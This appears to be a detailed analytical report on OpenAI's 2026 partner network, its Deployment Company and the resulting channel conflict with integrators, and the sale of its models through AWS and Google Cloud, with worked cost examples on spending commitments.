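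The dates also suggest that Select is mainly an entry level. LOW/CODE Agency had Select status within three weeks of the program's opening, and Techlusion had it within six. That is hardly enough time to find a customer with OpenAI and finish a project, so OpenAI must have relied on the firms' earlier work or on their applications. Kapase called a specialization the first requirement for moving up, which implies that a firm can be Select without one.

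OpenAI gives Advanced partners slightly more public recognition. Larson welcomed Eliza by name in Eliza's press release, and did the same two weeks later for Altimetrik (2026), an engineering company that works for several large banks. But he praised both in identical words, for "practical enterprise AI delivery experience across strategy, implementation, and adoption". This shows customers that OpenAI was willing to put an official's name to each firm. Eliza's release also includes a statement from a client, the education company Cengage, whose engineers use Codex for software maintenance. The client's statement is better evidence than Larson's because it describes a particular use and comes from someone with a stake in the result.

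A firm can be a partner without preferring OpenAI. Zeb calls itself "agnostic" and lists Anthropic among its partners, and Altimetrik works with Anthropic and Google. This may suit a customer that hasn't yet chosen a model, since a firm that can install any of them has less reason to push one. Eliza has committed exclusively to OpenAI, so it would find it harder to tell a customer that a rival's model was better.

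The name Select can confuse buyers because Anthropic and Google Cloud also use it for partner levels. A firm could be a Select partner of all three and have met a different standard for each. Redmond Channel Partner reports that Anthropic requires 10 certified people, two systems in use from the past 12 months and one published customer story. Buyers can check a firm against that list, but they have no similar list for OpenAI's Select level.

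Zeb promises a "100% outcome guarantee" on every project. The guarantee is zeb's own and probably depends on how its contract defines an outcome. Because the promise appears in an announcement about OpenAI, a hurried reader could easily think OpenAI stands behind it.

Select status therefore means that OpenAI has reviewed and accepted a firm's application, and that the firm's staff can get OpenAI's training and support. A customer can reasonably use it to draw up a first list of candidates. To choose among them, the customer would do better to ask which badges the people assigned to its project hold, when they earned them, and whether it can talk to a client that has been running a similar system for several months.

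### Security and checks on partners' work

A partner that installs an AI model often gets access to some of its customer's most sensitive data. If the integrator in the insurance example set the file permissions wrong, a clerk might ask an innocent question and get back a colleague's medical records, even though the model worked as OpenAI intended.

OpenAI's published criteria for partners contain very little about security. The June announcement lists secure connections to company data and responsible deployment among customers' needs, and credits partners with providing the "reliability, governance, and support enterprises expect". Larson wrote in July that training takes partners from the first talks with a customer "through secure production deployment", so the courses presumably cover security. None of these statements sets a requirement that partners must meet. Neither the announcement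 nor the program page requires partners to hold an independent security certificate, follow set rules for handling customers' data or report a breach. OpenAI may have such rules in its contracts with partners or in the partner portal, where customers can't read them.

OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026), updated in October, requires suppliers to protect sensitive information, report any actual or suspected security incident to OpenAI within 48 hours, and take part in audits. OpenAI can act against a supplier that seriously or persistently breaks the rules. The code applies to suppliers and "partners", but only those that provide goods or services to OpenAI or act on its behalf. An integrator working for an insurance company provides its services to the insurer, so the code probably doesn't cover most of what members of the Partner Network do. It might cover the Forward Deployed Experts.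 If they really work as an extension of OpenAI's team, or on a project that OpenAI partly pays for, one could argue that they act on its behalf. This is unclear because the code doesn't mention the Partner Network.

OpenAI has been stricter with partners that use its models for cybersecurity, where the abilities that help a defender find a weakness could also help an attacker. Its Daybreak Cyber partner program is separate from the Partner Network, admits firms selectively, and doesn't guarantee applicants access to a model. Partners may use the model only for limited, authorized tasks, with monitoring and human review, and OpenAI's engineers help build and test the safeguards before a product launches. When a partner runs the model as a service, the partner's trained staff operate it and the customer receives only the result. These conditions are also general and set no measurable standards,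 but OpenAI still publishes more about how it limits risk in this program than in the much larger Partner Network.

OpenAI hasn't published any process for inspecting the systems that partners install, but it has some indirect ways of noticing bad work. Someone has to confirm a partner's projects before they count toward a higher level, and OpenAI has advertised for a person to check partners' claims for funding. Its engineers and salespeople would also probably hear about a serious failure on a joint project. However, confirming that a project took place and that a payment is due doesn't test whether the system's permissions are right, and OpenAI may have nobody involved in a small project. A customer that wants someone to test the system, or wants prompt notice of a breach, should write both into its own contract with the partner.

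## Why OpenAI needs partners it also competes with

OpenAI pays outside firms to learn how to install its models, and since May 2026 it has also controlled a company that sells the same service. The argument for doing both is roughly that companies get less out of AI than they could, because putting a model to work is harder than buying access to it, and OpenAI's own staff could do only a small part of that work. By this reasoning, outside firms will train people and find customers for OpenAI even if it sometimes competes with them. OpenAI has said publicly that no single company can serve every customer, but it has said much less about why partners should accept the competition.

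### Is deployment what holds companies back?

Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell help with adopting AI, describe a gap between what models can do and how people use them. Arnaud Fournier, the chief technology officer of OpenAI's new services company, says the gap has never been so large, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Nicholas Lin, who works on financial products at Anthropic, described a similar gap in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*.

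There is less evidence from outside the labs. Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* cites a July 2025 MIT report that 95% of companies had seen no return on their AI investments. Mint adds that researchers blame poor implementation. But a company could also earn nothing because the models of early 2025 made too many mistakes, or because the task it gave them was never worth much. The models have improved enormously since then. If they had been the main obstacle, profits should have risen, yet Mint reported in late 2026 that AI had still not noticeably raised profits at the vast majority of companies. That favors OpenAI's explanation, though a new survey would be much better evidence than the 2025 figure.

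A more direct test comes from the Spanish bank BBVA, whose risk department had spent months building a tool to analyze credit risk. According to 赵, the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80% after an OpenAI engineer suggested having some AI agents check the output of others. Apparently the bank had access to good models but wasn't using them well. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and BBVA may have switched to a newer model along the way. The bank is also an investor in OpenAI's services company.

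### Could better models do the integration themselves?

If deployment is the bottleneck, AI might remove it. In February OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for managing AI agents. Denise Dresser, then chief revenue officer, said companies still lacked a simple way to use agents "without the need to rework everything," according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026). Four months later OpenAI was telling companies they had to redesign how they work and needed partners to help. Both statements can be true, because an agent may connect easily to old software while the department around it still has to change. But if Frontier works well, integrators will have less work to charge for.

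ChatGPT is already replacing paid software work on a very small scale. The owners of Tiny Things, a miniatures shop in Fargo, North Dakota, used it to build an inventory dashboard covering more than a thousand products. One owner guessed that hiring someone to build it would have cost about $50,000, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pagará hasta USD 8.000 al mes a quienes enseñen ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI published the story to promote its own program, and the guess may be high, but the shop would once have had to pay a programmer for the dashboard.

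An insurance company is a harder case. In the invented claims project, the integrator charged $1.5 million for five months of work. Codex could probably write most of the tests and most of the code that connects the model to the claims database. Somebody would still have to decide which clerks may see medical records, answer for mistakes and persuade the staff to use the system. If writing code makes up 60% of the bill and AI cuts that cost by two thirds, the bill falls to $900,000. The integrator earns less from this insurer, but smaller insurers may now be able to afford a project.

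Partners therefore take a risk when they train people for OpenAI work, and the risk is greatest for firms that mainly supply programmers. Knowledge of a customer's business should stay valuable for longer than programming skill. Russell Goodenough, who leads AI work in the UK and Australia for the integrator CGI, made that argument in CRN's *OpenAI Debuts $4B AI Services Company As Rival Anthropic Builds Its Own*. He said large companies trust firms like his with their security and their existing systems. He wants CGI to be the first to replace a customer's ERP system, the software that runs accounts, stock and orders, with one built on AI.

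### The OpenAI Deployment Company

On 11 May OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, which sends forward-deployed engineers into large organizations. A typical job starts with a study of where AI would be most useful. The engineers and the customer's managers then pick a few processes to change, and the engineers build, test and install the systems. The company does the work of both a consultancy and a systems integrator, the two kinds of firm OpenAI was most eager to sign up as partners a month later.

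Nineteen outside firms put more than $4 billion into OpenAI's AI consulting arm. The private equity firm TPG leads the group, which includes Goldman Sachs, SoftBank and, more surprisingly, the consultancies Capgemini, McKinsey and Bain & Company. OpenAI keeps a majority stake and control. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026), the investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and capped profits. If the 17.5% is an annual rate, which Axios doesn't specify, the guarantee comes to about $700 million a year on $4 billion. A guarantee that large would give OpenAI a strong reason to steer profitable projects to its own engineers.

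The company has grown mainly by buying other firms. Its first acquisition, the London consultancy Tomoro, had about 150 engineers and deployment specialists and had worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. In July it agreed to buy Northslope for an undisclosed price. Northslope's founders came from the data company Palantir. The deal brought the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). OpenAI is also lending the company some of its own engineers.

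OpenAI doesn't publish its total number of engineers. The financial magazine Barron's searched LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions, and estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had 800 forward-deployed engineers combined in mid-November. OpenAI probably has more than half, since Mint, which carried the Barron's analysis, says Anthropic hasn't kept up with it in this area.

Even on a generous estimate, OpenAI has far too few engineers to serve its customers alone. Colin Jarvis, who runs its in-house program, says a team has one to five engineers and stays with a customer for months or years. If OpenAI had 600 engineers and sent them out in threes, it could serve 200 customers at a time. The Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners alone sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and over a million businesses use OpenAI's products. IBM, by comparison, has 130,000 consultants on the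 software platform it is building OpenAI's tools into. Finding enough engineers is a bigger obstacle for OpenAI than paying them. At an assumed $400,000 a year each, $4 billion would pay for 2,000 engineers for five years.

OpenAI needs partners, but it may not leave them the best work. The Deployment Company gives priority to organizations that have worked with OpenAI for a long time, which are likely to be large and willing to spend. Its engineers also learn early what OpenAI's next models will be able to do, which gives them a considerable advantage over an ordinary integrator.

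OpenAI wants these customers for more than the fees. Palantir began sending engineers to its clients in the mid-2000s, and their work eventually produced components it could reuse in its product, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook*. OpenAI likewise expects to learn which systems it can repeat elsewhere. The Decoder also regards DeployCo as protection in case customers can one day easily swap one developer's model for another's. Emma Rowand, an analyst at the investment firm Activant Capital, told Barron's that the labs' services companies are "land-grab vehicles" meant to make customers dependent.

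Jessica Davis, an analyst at Omdia, told Channel Dive in May that OpenAI was after the revenue that now goes to Accenture, Deloitte and Cognizant for installing AI. But her colleague Peter Bryant expected OpenAI and Anthropic to rely on such firms. He thought the labs needed their own engineers because customers won't wait for partners to finish training, by which time a newer model may be out.

There is no sign yet that OpenAI needs fewer engineers of its own as partners catch up, as we would expect if Bryant's explanation were complete. In November, when Colleen Kapase expected to pass 300,000 badges, OpenAI advertised a record number of jobs for forward-deployed engineers, according to Mint. Davis and Bryant are probably both right. OpenAI needs partners for most of the work but also wants a good share of the most valuable projects for itself.

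The budgets are consistent with that. The Deployment Company started with $4 billion, about 27 times the $150 million that OpenAI set aside for partners. The comparison is a little unfair, because outside investors supplied the $4 billion and expect it back with a profit, while much of the partner fund is a subsidy.

### Channel conflict

Channel conflict is competition between a vendor and its own partners for the same customer or the same work. If OpenAI's Deployment Company bids against Accenture to install ChatGPT at a bank, that is channel conflict. Accenture depends on OpenAI for the product, the training and its rank in the Partner Network, and it may already have told OpenAI about the bank when the two compared customer lists. A bid by Accenture against IBM, or by the Deployment Company against Anthropic's similar company, Ode, is ordinary competition because neither bidder supplies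 the other.

OpenAI and an integrator come into conflict when both want to install the system, but not when OpenAI sells the licenses and leaves installation to the integrator. In *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Building “Everywhere Ecosystems”*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Smith (2026) finds that both labs equip integrators for high-margin projects and compete with them for the same projects.

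### A large customer that both want

Suppose the insurance company now wants AI agents in every department and has $20 million to spend. An integrator that has maintained the insurer's computers for ten years brings the project to OpenAI, hoping to sell it jointly, but the Deployment Company also wants the project.

OpenAI's engineers might design the first agent for $3 million and leave the integrator $17 million of work in the other departments. The integrator could then be better off, since the insurer might not have approved such a large project without OpenAI's engineers. But the Deployment Company could also build all the agents itself for $15 million and leave the integrator $5 million for training and maintenance. The integrator would then have lost most of a project that it found. Next time it might recommend Anthropic's Claude, or tell OpenAI nothing until the contract was signed,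 and co-selling can't work if partners are afraid to say who their customers are.

OpenAI has promised that the Deployment Company will work "closely with and alongside" the consultancies in its Frontier Alliances and the wider industry. The announcement doesn't explain who leads a project when both sides want it, or whether a partner that brings in a customer keeps that customer. Many vendors settle these questions through deal registration, and OpenAI may do so in its contracts.

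Kapase wants partners' engineers to work as an extension of OpenAI's team, which would do more to relieve the shortage of engineers than to resolve channel conflict. An integrator that has served an insurer for a decade doesn't want to become an extension of OpenAI's team there, because it may lose the customer relationship to OpenAI even if it earns good fees. OpenAI also describes the Deployment Company as "an extension of OpenAI," and it shares in that company's profits but not in the integrators'.

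Capgemini belongs to the Frontier Alliances, competes with the Deployment Company and owns part of it. The stake would make up for little of the profit Capgemini lost to the Deployment Company. If Capgemini held 1% and lost a project worth $1 million in profit, its share would be about $10,000, assuming the Deployment Company made the same profit. An early look at OpenAI's plans is probably worth more. In May, Axios gave that early look as the generous explanation for why three consultancies had invested. The cynical explanation was that OpenAI had persuaded them to help pay for their own "disintermediation," meaning that OpenAI would deal with their clients directly.

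IBM is the best evidence that partners will invest anyway. In August, three months after the Deployment Company's launch, IBM agreed to put OpenAI-trained engineers into its consulting business (Greiner, 2026, *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*). It also promised to train its consultants and sales staff, sell jointly with OpenAI and meet a sales target, according to Forrester's *IBM Validates OpenAI’s Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy*. IBM must have known that OpenAI was building a rival service. But it has long depended on other companies, and at least 40% of its consulting revenue already involves a partner's products.

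Forrester, which advises companies on buying technology, concludes that OpenAI needs service providers to reach enough customers, even though it is building its own deployment force. Forrester was less impressed by the Frontier Alliances, which it called "vaguely defined." It advises IBM's customers to test the new partnership by asking IBM for an improvement to OpenAI's product and checking whether it soon appears in OpenAI's plans.

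### A small business offered free help

Under OpenWorks, a pilot that began in November 2026 in 20 American cities, OpenAI pays local people with AI skills to help small businesses. Each business chooses a task, pays nothing and gets three months of ChatGPT Business, the version for companies. It must be independently owned and can't be a software company or have venture capital or private equity owners. The helpers, called OpenWorks Partners in OpenAI's *OpenWorks*, earn up to $8,000 a month for four full days with local businesses and one workshop.

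A hypothetical two-person consultancy in Fargo belongs to the Partner Network and charges $1,200 a day to set up ChatGPT for local shops. A hardware store was about to hire it for three days but takes free help that OpenAI pays for instead, and the consultancy loses $3,600. This is channel conflict because OpenAI is subsidizing competition with its own partner. If the consultancy had no agreement with OpenAI, this would be ordinary competition from a subsidized rival, though the loss would feel much the same to its owners.

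OpenAI has a partial remedy. Infobae reports that the company encourages software and AI consultancies to apply to OpenWorks and do this work alongside their usual business. If OpenAI accepted the Fargo consultancy and the workshop took a full day, the consultancy would earn up to $1,600 a day, more than it normally charges. Consultancies that OpenAI turned down would lose out. It's unclear how many there will be, because OpenAI hasn't said how many helpers it wants or how much it will spend.

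The damage is probably small because many of these businesses would never have hired a consultant. A miniatures shop, for example, is unlikely to spend $50,000 on a dashboard. Some may hire a local consultancy after seeing what ChatGPT can do.

OpenWorks also looks too expensive to replace partners. If a shop with five employees went on to pay $30 a month for each of them, OpenAI would need nearly 11 months of payments to recover the cost of a single $1,600 day, before counting the cost of running the model. This supports Smith's argument that small businesses are too many and too scattered for a lab to serve with customized help. He expects the labs to need resellers and similar firms that these customers already trust. OpenAI is also trying a cheaper approach. *Helping small businesses put AI to work*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, announced a partnership with America's SBDC,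 a network of small business development centers, to train advisers who already work with such companies.

### Partners that work with several developers

Most partners limit their dependence on OpenAI by working with its competitors too. Justin Copie of Innovative Solutions called it "a little short-sighted" to bet a business on OpenAI alone, because some customers will choose Anthropic. *How Solution Providers Are ‘Exploring’ OpenAI And Anthropic Partnerships* (Haranas, 2026) reports a technical reason from Jay Modh, chief executive of the partner firm Intuitive.ai, who finds Anthropic's models good at financial modeling and insurance, and OpenAI's good at conversation. Those relative strengths may not last, since major new models come out every few weeks, but such frequent change is also a reason to keep more than one developer available.

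Copie can be neutral because his firm earns money from either developer's models as long as the customer runs them on AWS. But Forrester, which has no stake in AWS sales, gives customers similar advice. It tells them not to rely only on OpenAI's models, since companies are learning to split a job among agents that use different models. It also tells customers to expect to deal with both OpenAI and IBM, rather than buy OpenAI's technology through a contract with IBM alone.

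Working with two developers costs more, because engineers have to train twice and keep both sets of skills current. Many firms evidently think Anthropic's products are worth learning, since Anthropic had issued about 85,000 certifications across some 2,000 partner companies by late August. Others were still deciding, including SHI International, one of the largest American resellers, which told Haranas in September that it was "exploring" partnerships with both labs.

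A partner can't escape channel conflict by moving to Anthropic, which has Ode. But a partner that can install either developer's models has some bargaining power. If the Deployment Company takes too many of its projects, the partner can recommend Claude to the next customer, and OpenAI loses both the license revenue and the installation work. OpenAI therefore has a reason to treat such firms fairly even where no written rule requires it. Eliza, which works only with OpenAI, can't make that threat without first retraining its engineers.

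## Selling OpenAI's models through AWS and Google Cloud

Until late April 2026, a company could get OpenAI's best models from OpenAI or through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but not through AWS or Google Cloud, so an expert in selling through those two clouds would have been of limited use to OpenAI. On 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their contract and ended the exclusive arrangement. AWS began offering the models the next day, and Google Cloud agreed to do so in October.

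### What Microsoft gave up and what it kept

Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published the previous October, OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, but those offered through an API had to stay on Azure. Since the revision, OpenAI can serve all its products to customers on any cloud (OpenAI, 2026).

Microsoft is still OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder. New OpenAI products go to Azure first unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, while Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI. TagTeam's news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of revenue and says the companies haven't disclosed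 the cap. OpenAI's summary of the terms contains no exception for sales through other clouds, so Microsoft probably earns something when a customer uses OpenAI's models on AWS.

OpenAI had begun preparing to sell through AWS before it revised its contract with Microsoft. In February, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI and that AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute OpenAI's agent platform, Frontier. Scott Rosecrans had moved from AWS to OpenAI by then. On 23 April, four days before the revision, OpenAI advertised for a salesperson specializing in AWS, at $302,000 to $335,000 a year plus equity. The new contract made knowledge of AWS much more valuable to OpenAI, but it can't have started the hiring.

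### On AWS, from preview to general use

On 28 April, AWS gave some customers early access, in a limited preview, to OpenAI's latest models on Amazon Bedrock, Codex, and a new service called Bedrock Managed Agents (Amazon, 2026). The service supplies what an agent needs besides a model, such as memory that lasts between sessions and an identity that limits what the agent can access. At the launch, OpenAI's Denise Dresser said building with the models on AWS was now as easy as "a click of a button", according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI’s AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026).

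The models and Codex became generally available in June, so AWS customers could build them into systems they rely on. At first they ran only in American data centers, and GPT-5.5, the newer of the two models, ran in only one AWS region, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services*. AWS added the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July, two cybersecurity models for approved customers on 11 August, and GPT-6 Astra on 8 September.

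In November OpenAI made ChatGPT Enterprise easier to buy through the AWS Marketplace, the online store where AWS customers buy other companies' software. ChatGPT Enterprise is a finished product for employees, whereas Bedrock customers pay for each use of a model, usually inside software their own programmers have written. The people who choose ChatGPT Enterprise may not work with the people who manage the company's cloud.

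The latest additions came on 1 December at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, where Sam Altman appeared on stage with AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman. OpenAI is offering customers in essential services a total of up to $25 million in AWS credits to spend on its cybersecurity models. Each customer can get $50,000, so the credits would reach at most 500 customers. AWS's salespeople can use the credits to attract customers until they expire on 31 March 2027.

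OpenAI and AWS also introduced a joint engineering program, in which forward-deployed engineers from AWS, OpenAI and the OpenAI Deployment Company will work together inside the customer's AWS environment. The AWS engineers mainly handle the cloud infrastructure and keep the system running, while OpenAI's choose the model and decide how to apply it, according to unwire.hk's *AWS re:Invent 2026 Sam Altman 現身 AWS 與 OpenAI 擴大 AI 合作* (2026). The finished system stays in the customer's AWS account. This is a new form of channel conflict for integrators that install AI on AWS, because their two suppliers may now jointly do the same work for customers.

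AWS therefore offers nearly everything a large customer would want from OpenAI, although Bedrock Managed Agents was still in public preview on 1 December. unwire.hk lists JPMorgan Chase, Amgen, Autodesk, Box and the research platform AlphaSense among the companies using OpenAI's models on AWS. AlphaSense, which has more than 8,000 customers, sells them a research agent that runs on the models. Others on the list may be at an earlier stage. When OpenAI announced general availability in June, Autodesk said only that its teams were evaluating the models.

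### On Google Cloud, still a preview

Google Cloud is about six months behind AWS. On 21 October it agreed to offer OpenAI's models and Codex in Model Garden, its catalog of AI models. The first release was a private preview of GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper models. Customers need an invitation and may use the models for development and internal testing, but not in a system that serves their own customers or staff, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). OpenAI expected general availability "in the coming weeks" but gave no date.

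OpenAI's models were still in private preview on Google Cloud on 29 October, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). Neither company appears to have announced general availability since then, although more than six weeks have passed since the agreement. This is consistent with Colleen Kapase's remark in November that OpenAI was only starting to sell with Google Cloud. An insurance company could use an OpenAI model to process its claims through AWS today but, as far as is publicly known, could only test one through Google Cloud.

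Google was already an OpenAI supplier when it agreed to distribute OpenAI's models. EconoTimes cites a CNBC report that OpenAI used Google Cloud in 2025 to run ChatGPT and its API, and Google also supported gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download.

### Why a company buys a model through its cloud

OpenAI's models cost the same on Bedrock as they do from OpenAI. The main reason to buy them on Bedrock is committed spending. A large company often promises to spend a certain amount with its cloud provider over one or more years in return for a discount. Google, for example, takes 10% off its Gemini Enterprise product for customers who commit to a monthly sum for one year and 20% for those who commit for three, according to Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026). The customer's purchases then count toward its commitment. If OpenAI's models count, the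 customer can pay for them with money it has already promised to the cloud provider.

Buying this way also involves less paperwork. A company that buys from OpenAI directly has to negotiate a contract, approve OpenAI as a supplier and process another set of invoices. In a big company, the approval can take longer than testing the model. Google Cloud customers can switch between models from different developers without separate contracts and receive a single invoice, according to JC's *Google Cloud expande a escolha e flexibilidade* (2026).

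Security approval works in a similar way. A bank that runs its systems on AWS has already examined how AWS encrypts data, controls access and records what users do. Amazon applies the same controls to OpenAI's models on Bedrock, and says that customers don't have to share data with OpenAI and that nobody uses their data to train models. OpenAI claimed only that the AWS route "helps reduce friction" in purchasing and security review, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI brings frontier AI to existing AWS environments*. That modest claim seems right, because the bank's security staff can skip many questions about where the data goes but still have to decide which employees may see what and whether the model is accurate enough for the job.

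The cloud provider usually keeps part of each sale, but AWS's and Google's shares of OpenAI's sales are not public. Suppose a customer spends $100 on an OpenAI model on Bedrock and AWS keeps $20. If OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of the remaining $80, it pays $16 and has $64 left. On a direct $100 sale, it would pay Microsoft $20 and have $80 left, but it would also have to pay for the computers that run the model. On Bedrock, the models run on AWS's own systems, so AWS's share may cover that cost. Either route could leave OpenAI with more money, depending on unpublished terms.

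### An unspent commitment

Suppose an insurance company's contract with AWS commits it to spend $12 million over three years and to pay any shortfall at the end. With a year to go, it expects to finish $800,000 short. It also plans to spend $1 million that year on an OpenAI model to process claims.

If the insurer buys from OpenAI directly, it pays OpenAI $1 million and still owes AWS $800,000 for services it never used, a total of $1.8 million. If it buys the same model at the same price through Bedrock, the first $800,000 counts toward the unused part of its AWS commitment and only $200,000 is extra. It then spends $1 million in total and saves $800,000.

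The saving disappears if the insurer was going to spend the full $12 million anyway. The model would then cost $1 million on either route, and the insurer could at most use its higher spending to negotiate a better discount next time. If the claims system takes five months to build, the insurer will use the model for only seven months of the year. It would then spend about $583,000 at the same monthly rate, leaving some $217,000 of the commitment unspent. A salesperson who knows how much of a customer's commitment remains and when it runs out therefore knows whom to call and when. The customer's account manager at AWS would have that information, but OpenAI's own sales staff normally would not.

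AWS makes less money this way in the short run. If the insurer had bought directly from OpenAI, AWS would have collected $800,000 without providing anything in return. Through Bedrock it collects $1 million, but if it keeps a fifth, it has to pass $800,000 on to OpenAI and cover the cost of running the model from the remaining $200,000. AWS has good reason to accept this, because a customer that has just paid $800,000 for nothing will commit to much less in its next contract or move some of its business to Google.

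### What counts toward a commitment

The example works only if the purchase counts toward the commitment, which is clearer for some OpenAI products than for others. Amazon says customers can count toward existing AWS commitments their use of OpenAI's models on Bedrock and of Codex when it runs through Bedrock.

It is less certain whether purchases of ChatGPT Enterprise count toward a customer's AWS spending commitment. OpenAI didn't mention commitments when it announced that companies could buy the product more easily through the AWS Marketplace. AWS may well count these purchases, in full or up to a limit, but the rule for Bedrock doesn't establish that. AWS supplies the computing for every request on Bedrock, whereas it may do little more than handle the payment for ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI runs. AWS would then have less reason to count the full price. A buyer with a large unspent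 commitment should get an answer from AWS in writing before signing.

Google Cloud customers buy the use of OpenAI's models through the Google Cloud Marketplace, and Google counts that spending toward their existing commitments. The spending also counts toward Flexible Savings Plans, under which a customer commits to a monthly sum and gets cheaper use of models from any of the included developers, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*. A "Marketplace purchase" on Google Cloud therefore includes paying for a model as it is used, which on AWS happens through Bedrock. The October agreement covers OpenAI's models and Codex, and neither company announced that Google would sell ChatGPT Enterprise.

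### How large the route can be

Anthropic has sold its models through AWS and Google Cloud for years, and its accounts give the best idea of how much business can come this way. In 2025, 47% of its revenue came through the two clouds, according to a Reuters report, carried by CNA, on Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing.

OpenAI will probably not reach that proportion soon, because it earns a lot from people who pay for ChatGPT themselves and have no cloud contract, while Anthropic depends more on businesses. But OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion, so even a tenth of it would be $5 billion a year. Some of that would replace direct sales, because a company with an unspent AWS commitment may move its existing OpenAI work to Bedrock. Similarly, the 47% shows how many of Anthropic's customers prefer to buy through a cloud, but not how many of them would otherwise have bought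 from Anthropic directly.

### Distributing a competitor's models

Google develops Gemini, which competes directly with OpenAI's models, and is an investor in Anthropic. Amazon has backed Anthropic for years, sells Anthropic's models on Bedrock, and has its own models. Both companies now distribute OpenAI's models, and both mainly cite customer choice as the reason.

Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, said customers should be able to pick the right model for each job, which would improve quality and lower their costs. He had earlier told Reuters that Google Cloud is an open platform and welcomes any model that is popular with developers. Amazon likewise says a founding principle of Bedrock is that customers should choose the best model for each use. OpenAI's Greg Brockman explained the Google Cloud agreement by saying it makes OpenAI's models available "where customers are already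 building", according to *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026).

These explanations are plausible, but each company also has a financial interest that it mentions less often. If a customer has decided on GPT-6, Google can either lose the whole sale to AWS or Microsoft, or keep the customer and earn money from the computing. The customer's data and other software then stay on Google Cloud, and Google can try to sell the customer Gemini later. Amazon has also invested in OpenAI, which gives it another reason to want OpenAI's sales to grow, just as it wants Anthropic's to.

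Google also advertises its cloud as the only large one with all three leading closed models (those not released for download). AWS sells Claude and OpenAI's models too, so Google can make this claim only because AWS doesn't have Gemini. Google is willing to sell competitors' models on its own cloud, but it still keeps Gemini off AWS, its largest cloud competitor.

Selling through AWS and Google Cloud lets OpenAI reach customers who might never have signed a contract with it, but OpenAI risks losing them to competitors. These customers deal with the cloud provider and see Claude and Gemini in the same catalog. Google promotes how easily customers can switch models based on price and performance, and its savings plans give the same discount whichever developer they choose. If Gemini does the job for less, a customer can move to it with very little effort. OpenAI would have more warning, and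 more chance to object, if it held the contract itself.

Cloud providers also compete with OpenAI for partner firms' attention. The Next Web reports that Google Cloud set up a $750 million fund in 2026 for partners that install AI agents, five times what OpenAI has set aside for its own partners. The article also reports that Microsoft is releasing its own models, perhaps to prepare for a time when OpenAI's are only one of many choices on Azure.

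Selling OpenAI's models through AWS and Google Cloud is difficult because those companies' salespeople have many other products to sell. A Google salesperson can meet a sales target with Gemini, and an AWS salesperson can meet one with Claude or with ordinary storage and computing. Neither company has said whether its sales staff earn as much from selling OpenAI's models as from selling these other products.

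### The skills OpenAI advertises for

OpenAI's job advertisements show that it is looking for people with experience of this kind of selling. The most demanding role is *Partner Director* for its alliance with AWS in Japan, which requires direct experience of working with AWS as a partner and detailed knowledge of three specialist subjects.

ACE, short for APN Customer Engagements, is the system AWS uses to share sales leads with members of its own partner program, the AWS Partner Network (APN). A partner enters the customer's name, what the customer wants to do, how much it might spend and when it is likely to decide. AWS reviews the entry and, if it approves, can bring in its salesperson for that customer. AWS can also send leads to partners. An experienced person knows how to describe a deal so that AWS's staff see what they would gain from helping, and keeps the entry up to date so that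 OpenAI gets credit for its part in the sale.

Someone who knows the AWS Marketplace knows how to get a product listed and how to agree on a special price with one large customer while still billing through AWS. They also know what the customer can charge to its commitment, which was worth $800,000 in the insurer's case.

The third is partner funding, the money AWS pays toward trials and installation projects likely to increase use of its cloud. Each source of money has its own conditions, and a partner often needs approval before work starts, so one that learns about the funding late may be unable to claim it. If a trial of a claims system costs $50,000 and AWS is willing to pay half, a partner director who knows the rules can offer it to the customer for $25,000.

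OpenAI's *Partner Director* for the wider Asia-Pacific region, based in Singapore, has almost the same duties, but knowledge of ACE and the rest is only a preferred qualification. The Japanese advertisement also asks for existing contacts inside AWS Japan, which may be why OpenAI is stricter there. OpenAI's *Partner Director, India* also focuses on AWS. In San Francisco, OpenAI offers $380,000 to $420,000 plus equity to a director who would manage its relationship with a leading cloud provider and who understands committed spending. That is more than it offers the director who works with integrators specializing in AWS.

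OpenAI also needs people to process sales made through cloud providers. Its *Deal Desk Lead, Cloud Marketplaces & Partnerships* helps put these sales together, and its *Order Management & Billing Lead, Cloud Marketplaces & Partnerships* handles the orders and payments that follow. OpenAI bills and collects payment from customers who buy ChatGPT Enterprise directly. When a customer buys through AWS, AWS does both, and OpenAI has to match the payment it receives to the right customer and number of licenses. Mistakes could annoy a customer who was promised that buying through AWS would be simpler.

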